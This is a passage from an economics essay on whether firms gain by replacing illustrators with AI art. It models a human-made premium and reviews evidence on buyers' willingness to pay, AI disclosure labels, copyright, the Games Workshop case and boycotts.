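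Lenders were willing to back the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Shed $22 Billion of Buyout Debt After Record EA Deal* (2026) reports that investors placed $45 billion of orders for almost $15 billion of the debt, though a high interest rate may have attracted them more than hopes about AI.

The sale of EA closed in August 2026. Gach (2026), in *Fans Fear EA Bloodbath Amid $700 Million In Reported Cost Cutting*, cites a Bloomberg report that EA promised its lenders $700 million a year in cuts, including $170 million in "organizational efficiencies", which Gach reads as layoffs. If the interest rate on the $20 billion debt were 7%, EA would owe $1.4 billion a year in interest, and the cuts would cover half of it.

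None of these reports gives AI's share of the $700 million, and some of it will come from ordinary cost-cutting. EA has moved customer support to cheaper contractors abroad as well as to AI, and Gach notes that EA has promised to keep low-quality AI material out of its finished games. Outlook Respawn's *EA is private now* reports that a company filing credited the chief executive with progress on generative AI. EA also cut support, IT and safety staff that year, but the filing doesn't connect the two.

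Debt of this kind does not make lower prices more likely, because interest is a fixed cost each year. EA also needs the money, so it has little reason to share any of the saving with players.

Smaller companies face pressure from investors mainly when they need to raise money. An investor who can fund only one game would choose one that costs $110,000 and makes a $190,000 profit over one that costs $200,000 and makes a $100,000 profit. An investor with money for both should still fund the second, since a 50% return is very good. Firms that keep paying artists can therefore offer a lower return than firms that adopt AI, as long as it beats whatever else their investors could do with the money.

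### The reasons firms give

Firms' public explanations do not clearly distinguish these kinds of pressure. Nexon's chief executive cited survival, Zalando cited reaching more markets, and the board-game maker on Gamefound cited quality. According to Forrester, nine in ten American marketing agencies use AI to cut costs. These explanations may be sincere, but a company that wanted a higher margin would also have reason to tell its customers and staff that it had no choice.

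If a survey simply offered "competitive pressure" as a reason for adopting AI, a manager could tick it after losing a contract to a cheaper rival, after a difficult meeting with shareholders, or after reading that everyone else was adopting. It would be more useful to ask whether the firm had lost sales to an adopter before it switched, and what happened to its prices afterwards. A firm that had lost no sales and kept its prices the same probably adopted for profit.

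Surveys of buyers are better evidence of whether firms must adopt. Most of the multinational advertisers that WFA surveyed had changed how they pay agencies because of AI or intended to, so an agency that keeps doing everything by hand can expect clients to ask why it costs more. A large games publisher that still charges $70, as its rivals do, would need other evidence that it was losing players.

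## When a firm that keeps paying artists stays profitable

When publisher A switched to AI portraits and publisher B kept its illustrators, B's profit fell from $6 to $4.17 per player in the market. That calculation assumed that players like both kinds of portrait equally. If players would pay more for B's game because people drew the portraits, B loses less, or possibly nothing.

### A premium as large as the saving

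The *human-made premium* is the extra amount a buyer will pay for a product because people made it. If every player has a premium of h dollars for B's game, a player at distance x from A finds the two games equally good when

pA + 12x = pB − h + 12(1 − x)

Each publisher then chooses its best price as before. B's markup is 12 + (h − 6)/3, where 6 is A's saving on each copy, and B's profit per player is that markup squared, then divided by 24.

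| Premium | A's price | B's price | B's share of players | A's profit per player | B's profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $28 | $30 | 42% | $8.17 | $4.17 |
| $3 | $27 | $31 | 46% | $7.04 | $5.04 |
| $6 | $26 | $32 | 50% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $9 | $25 | $33 | 54% | $5.04 | $7.04 |

B loses nothing if the premium is at least as large as the saving per copy. A smaller premium can still make refusing worthwhile, because switching has its own costs. If switching cost $1 per player, B would earn $5 by following A and $5.04 by keeping its illustrators with a premium of $3.

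Not every player needs to value human portraits. If a fifth of players would pay $15 more for them and the rest would pay nothing extra, the average premium is $3 and B still earns $5.04. In this model only the average premium matters, as long as neither publisher wins every player in either group.

Commissioned art is paid for with a lump sum, which the original publisher could save by switching to AI. With no close rival, it would need a premium of about $8.40 per player to make up for that $90,000. With that premium, it would charge about $44.20 and sell about 11,400 copies.

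B can test whether players will pay more for an illustrator's work by selling the same game with a choice of the illustrator's portraits or AI ones, labeling each version, and charging more for the illustrator's. Asking players if they would pay more is cheaper but much less reliable.

### What people say they would pay, and what they pay

In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made.

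Readers' willingness to pay looks different. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown wrote it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to finish it. A random draw then set the price, so readers had no reason to misstate what the ending was worth to them.

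Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. But the amount they would pay differed by only 0.2 cents from the other group's average of about 18 cents, and the time they would work was nearly the same. About 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made almost no difference to payment.

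The experiment could have missed a small effect. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher paid 4.8 cents more, so a rating drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower payment by only about 1.3 cents, probably too little for a sample of this size to detect. Readers were also halfway through the story when they chose, and might have been less willing to start a story with an AI label.

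In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, and another AI designed games by instructing the same agent. Buyers then stated how much they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for games that other participants had designed. Games by 180 professionals, including graphic designers and game developers, also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is the estimated human-made premium, about 2% of the price of a human-designed game, or 70 cents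 on a $32 game. It isn't statistically significant, though a premium of 6 cents would also fit the data. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

This is a poor test of what people would pay for hand-drawn art. The amateurs contributed about 60 words of instructions per game, and an AI agent wrote the code for every game on sale. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that buyers knew nothing about the designers as individuals, and that familiarity with a designer might create a preference that a label doesn't.

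The 10-cent gap also matters to B, because players' preference for the AI portrait itself would cancel part of whatever premium B can charge. Sellers may not anticipate this. Before watching the AI work, the amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents, so B's confidence in its illustrators is a poor guide to what players will pay.

An online summary of *What Will Be Scarce?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, describes an art experiment in which AI involvement eliminated the exclusivity premium, the extra that people pay for something others want and cannot have. This suggests that avoiding AI would help a painter who sells originals or a publisher with a numbered edition, but a game that anyone can order for $32 has little of this premium to protect.

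### Enough copies to spread the cost of the art

A firm can also afford to refuse AI because the saving is small next to its sales. The table shows the $90,000 saving divided by the number of copies sold at $40. The last column gives the premium that would make up for the lost saving if the market were that much smaller or larger and demand had the same shape.

| Copies sold | Saving per copy | Share of the price | Premium that replaces it |
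|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $90 | 225% | $60 |
| 10,000 | $9 | 22.5% | $8.40 |
| 100,000 | $0.90 | 2.3% | $0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.09 | 0.2% | $0.09 |

Large firms often buy more art too, so the better test is to divide the yearly saving by yearly profit. Games Workshop, the British company that makes the Warhammer miniatures, keeps AI out of its design work. Its *Annual report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of its studio at £21.9 million, about 3% of revenue, which covers sculpting, rules and translation as well as art. If AI could do all of this work for 90% less, profit before tax would rise by about 7%. A 90% cut in the art bill raised the invented publisher's profit by 90%.

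None of this helps when art is part of the cost of each copy, because a saving of $6 a portrait stays the same however many games B sells.

Small publishers have a fair complaint about shops and events that ban AI art. In *AI art bans are going to ruin small 3rd party creators*, the contributor with the book of 100 monsters argues that such books, without pictures, will look worse than those of large companies, which can afford the art. Art that costs $20,000 adds $200 to the cost of each copy if a publisher sells 100 books, but only $4 if it sells 5,000.

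Paying illustrators a royalty instead of a fee doesn't solve the problem for the smallest books. With a 10% royalty on a $30 book, 100 sales would bring them $300, or $3 a picture. The publisher could use fewer pictures, or stock images, which cost about $3 each on the subscription plan described earlier. But if it would drop the book without AI images, then under a ban readers wouldn't get the book and illustrators still wouldn't get any work.

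The complaint is weaker for a book that would sell 2,000 copies, where the art costs $10 a copy. A ban also protects small publishers that already pay for art from more new books competing for the same readers. A small publisher that knows its customers by name may be better able than a large one to earn a premium, if familiarity matters as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest it might.

### Buyers who can tell the difference

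B gains nothing from players' preference for human portraits if they can't tell which portraits people drew. Suppose players would pay $6 more for human portraits, but A's and B's look the same to them. They then value the two games equally, and B earns $4.17, the same as if they had no preference.

Buyers are bad at telling human work from AI work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, buyers who saw no labels thought that AI-designed games had a 59% chance of being human work and that human-designed games had a 58% chance. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed a public test in which 11,123 blog readers sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median reader got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

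Readers also tended to assume that people had made the pictures they liked. They were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had picked it as a favorite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, not far below the 52% expected by chance. Nobody bought anything in this test, and its readers were not typical shoppers. But if shoppers behave the same way, a firm that uses attractive AI pictures collects part of the premium for human-made art without claiming that people made them.

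The best evidence on purchases of unlabeled AI work comes from the book market. None of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. Books with more than a quarter AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% in mid-2026. Readers bought these books without a label, though a label might have deterred some of them.

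Labels help only if lying is risky. Suppose again that the premium is $6. If A admits that it uses AI, it earns $6 per player. If it claims that people drew its portraits and nobody finds out, it earns $8.17. If getting caught wiped out A's profit for the year, A would still earn more on average by lying unless the chance of getting caught were above about 27%.

Requiring firms to disclose their use of AI has a further weakness, because the penalty falls on the firms that comply. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required publishers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. According to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, about 20% of new releases in 2025 carried a disclosure, but publishers report their own use and enforcement is loose, so the real share is probably higher. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found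 that negative reviews criticized AI more in games with a disclosure than in comparable games without one. Some reviewers may have been reacting to the notice itself. The study counts complaints, so it doesn't show whether fewer people bought the games.

A "human-made" label gives firms better incentives, because firms that avoid AI want to display the label. If they all do, and false claims bring real penalties, buyers can assume that a game without the label uses AI.

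Somebody still has to check whether work was made with AI, and the Chaosium case shows how hard that is. Chaosium, a role-playing game publisher, had more than two dozen fan-made titles removed from the online shop DriveThruRPG because it suspected AI text, according to The Warhammer Wordforge (2026), in *Warhammer RPG Weekly*. Besides using detection software, Chaosium looked for signs such as perfect grammar, many lists and dull writing. Careful or dull human writers could fail such a test.

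A shop can make many wrong accusations when most sellers are honest. Suppose it has 1,000 titles, of which 100 contain AI text, and its check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The check correctly flags 80 titles and wrongly flags 45.

A certifier could instead inspect contracts, sketches and unfinished files to see how the art was made. If an inspection cost $2,000, it would add 20 cents to the cost of each copy of a game that sells 10,000 copies and $20 to the cost of each copy of a book that sells 100. Certification is therefore another cost that large sellers bear more easily.

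The certifier would also have to define "human-made". Games Workshop says AI now comes built into other companies' software, which makes it hard to claim that nobody outside its studio uses any. When its marketing showed some products incorrectly, the company investigated to make sure AI wasn't responsible.

A label won't protect B's premium for long if A could probably copy it without being caught or punished.

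### Pictures the firm needs to own

A publisher can have a reason to pay an artist even when buyers don't care who drew a picture. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that written instructions alone don't make someone the author of a picture an AI produces, although the person's own additions can still qualify for copyright. A rival may therefore be free to reprint a purely AI-made picture.

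This matters a lot for games. A contributor to the forum discussion about bans pointed out that copyright protects a board game's "skin" but not its mechanics. A publisher that fills its game with unprotected pictures therefore gives imitators much more to copy.

Games Workshop says its policy against AI will "protect the integrity and ownership of our IP" (intellectual property). The company earned £29.9 million in the year to May 2026 from licensing its worlds to video-game makers and others, more than the whole studio cost. A few AI pictures wouldn't end that income, since decades of older work would remain protected, but a company that depends on its characters has good reason to avoid doubts about who owns new ones.

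Paying artists is more profitable when the firm would otherwise lose more from copying, or from deals that fall through, than it would save on art. Suppose the invented publisher has a one in five chance of selling the film rights to its game for $500,000, and that no studio would buy them without clear ownership of the art. Owning the art is then worth $100,000 on average, slightly more than the $90,000 the publisher would save by using AI. A restaurant gets no such deals from owning a photograph of its noodles, and it loses almost nothing if somebody copies the photograph.

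Legal limits can also come from the people and brands in a picture, as the stock-image platform's rules on real brands and signed releases showed.

Adopters can work around some of these limits. A publisher might generate its pictures and then pay an artist to rework them substantially, giving up part of the saving for some copyright protection. Courts and lawmakers can also change the rules, so a firm that keeps paying artists takes a risk if it relies on copyright alone.

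### Companies that refused, and companies that got caught

Games Workshop appears to have profited from refusing AI. In the company's *Half-yearly report* (2026), published in January, the chief executive said that it did not allow AI content in its design processes and had hired more artists, writers and sculptors. In the year to May, revenue reached a record £659.7 million and profit before tax a record £275.7 million, while its prices rose by an average of 3%.

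Games Workshop was growing just as fast before its policy against AI became public. Pointon (2026) reports in *Games Workshop Group — Not bad for an ‘off year’* that sales in its core business grew by about 14%, 16% and 12% in the last three years, adjusted for exchange rates. He credits the latest rise to popular new products and growth across its sales channels, including about 1,000 more independent shops. Games Workshop paid for Pointon's research, but the growth rates suggest that refusing AI had little visible effect on sales.

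The share price rose by 36% in the year to late July 2026. By October the shares had lost a quarter of their value, according to *Warhammer : Des profits records, mais 25 % de valeur boursière envolée* (loicchezgusco, 2026), an article on a French-language games site. The share price is weak evidence too, because the AI policy was in place for both the end of the rise and the fall.

Games Workshop also has nearly every advantage that would help a firm keep paying artists instead of using AI. It spends a small share of its revenue on art, owns valuable characters, sells through 598 of its own shops, and has customers who paint the products by hand. Its success is therefore little evidence that the same policy would work for a publisher with none of these advantages.

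Press coverage can also make refusing AI look more profitable than it is. Suppose 1,000 small publishers refuse AI, 1,000 adopt it, and 50 in each group do very well for unrelated reasons. If journalists write only about the refusers that thrive, readers will hear of 50 successes and no failures, even though refusing made no difference.

Famous punishments also make getting caught seem more likely than it is, because these cases are famous only because somebody caught them. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that the publisher Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. But their sample contains about 2,900 novels with substantial AI text, and the best-selling one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies.

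Success stories about AI need the same caution. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 a book.

The effect of paying artists on profits is even harder to measure at large consumer brands. Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School, in Penn Today's *Does Coca-Cola’s AI ad herald a new era?*, says people tend to like a creative work less if they know AI made it. But people can dislike an advert and still buy the drink. Dove, Unilever's soap brand, pledged in 2024 never to use AI images in place of real women in its advertising. It's impossible to tell from Dove's sales what the pledge was worth, because they depend on so many other things.

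A fair test would compare similar firms before and after some of them switched to AI, including the firms that failed, as the studies of robots in French firms did.

### Boycotts as a way to create the premium

If buyers aren't already willing to pay more for human-made work, campaigners can try to persuade them to refuse AI products. A boycotter behaves like a buyer who would pay a very large premium for human-made work, so a small number of boycotters can be enough to keep a firm that pays artists profitable.

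Suppose one player in nine will not buy a game with AI portraits at any reasonable price. If publisher A adopts AI and publisher B keeps its illustrators, A charges $29, B charges $32, and B earns $5.33 per player in the market. B would earn the same by adopting AI too, because the boycotters would then buy from neither publisher. With slightly more boycotters, B earns more by keeping its illustrators.

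However, the boycott raises A's profit from $8.17 to $8.33 per player. B can count on its loyal buyers, so it cuts its price less, which lets A charge a dollar more. Both publishers would earn $6 if A went back to illustrators, so A has no reason to do so. In this example, the boycott keeps some illustrators in work but doesn't reverse A's decision to replace them.

In *Should EA avoid using AI art for non-research purposes?*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that a successful boycott could create a market for "organic art". Organic food sells even though it costs more than ordinary food. The contributor adds that many artists already support a boycott and that individuals can start one without waiting for governments. Like organic farming, this market would also need inspectors and a label that rivals can't freely copy.

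The payment experiments give reason to doubt that one in nine customers would join a boycott. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing, but those readers paid about the same under either label. Abel and Johnson point out that their readers chose in private, and that people might pay extra in public to show what they stand for. An organized boycott makes the choice public, so it could succeed where a label alone did not, but neither payment experiment tested that kind of social pressure.

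Other contributors to the debate think a boycott would often affect people who have not replaced a paid artist. One says his wife used AI to make 20 realistic pictures of land disputes to train people for conflict mediation in Uganda. She could not have afforded to commission them, so without AI the pictures would not exist and no artist would have been paid. Another complains that a vocal group can force everyone into one of two camps. If that happened, some buyers might value human-made work more and others might choose AI products out of irritation, so B's profit would depend on the average effect across buyers.

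A boycott can also punish the wrong sellers. It falls first on human artists whose work happens to look artificial and on firms that disclose their use of AI, which gives other firms more reason to hide theirs. Campaigners could avoid some of this harm by targeting only sellers large enough to pay for art easily, which would exempt the monster book.
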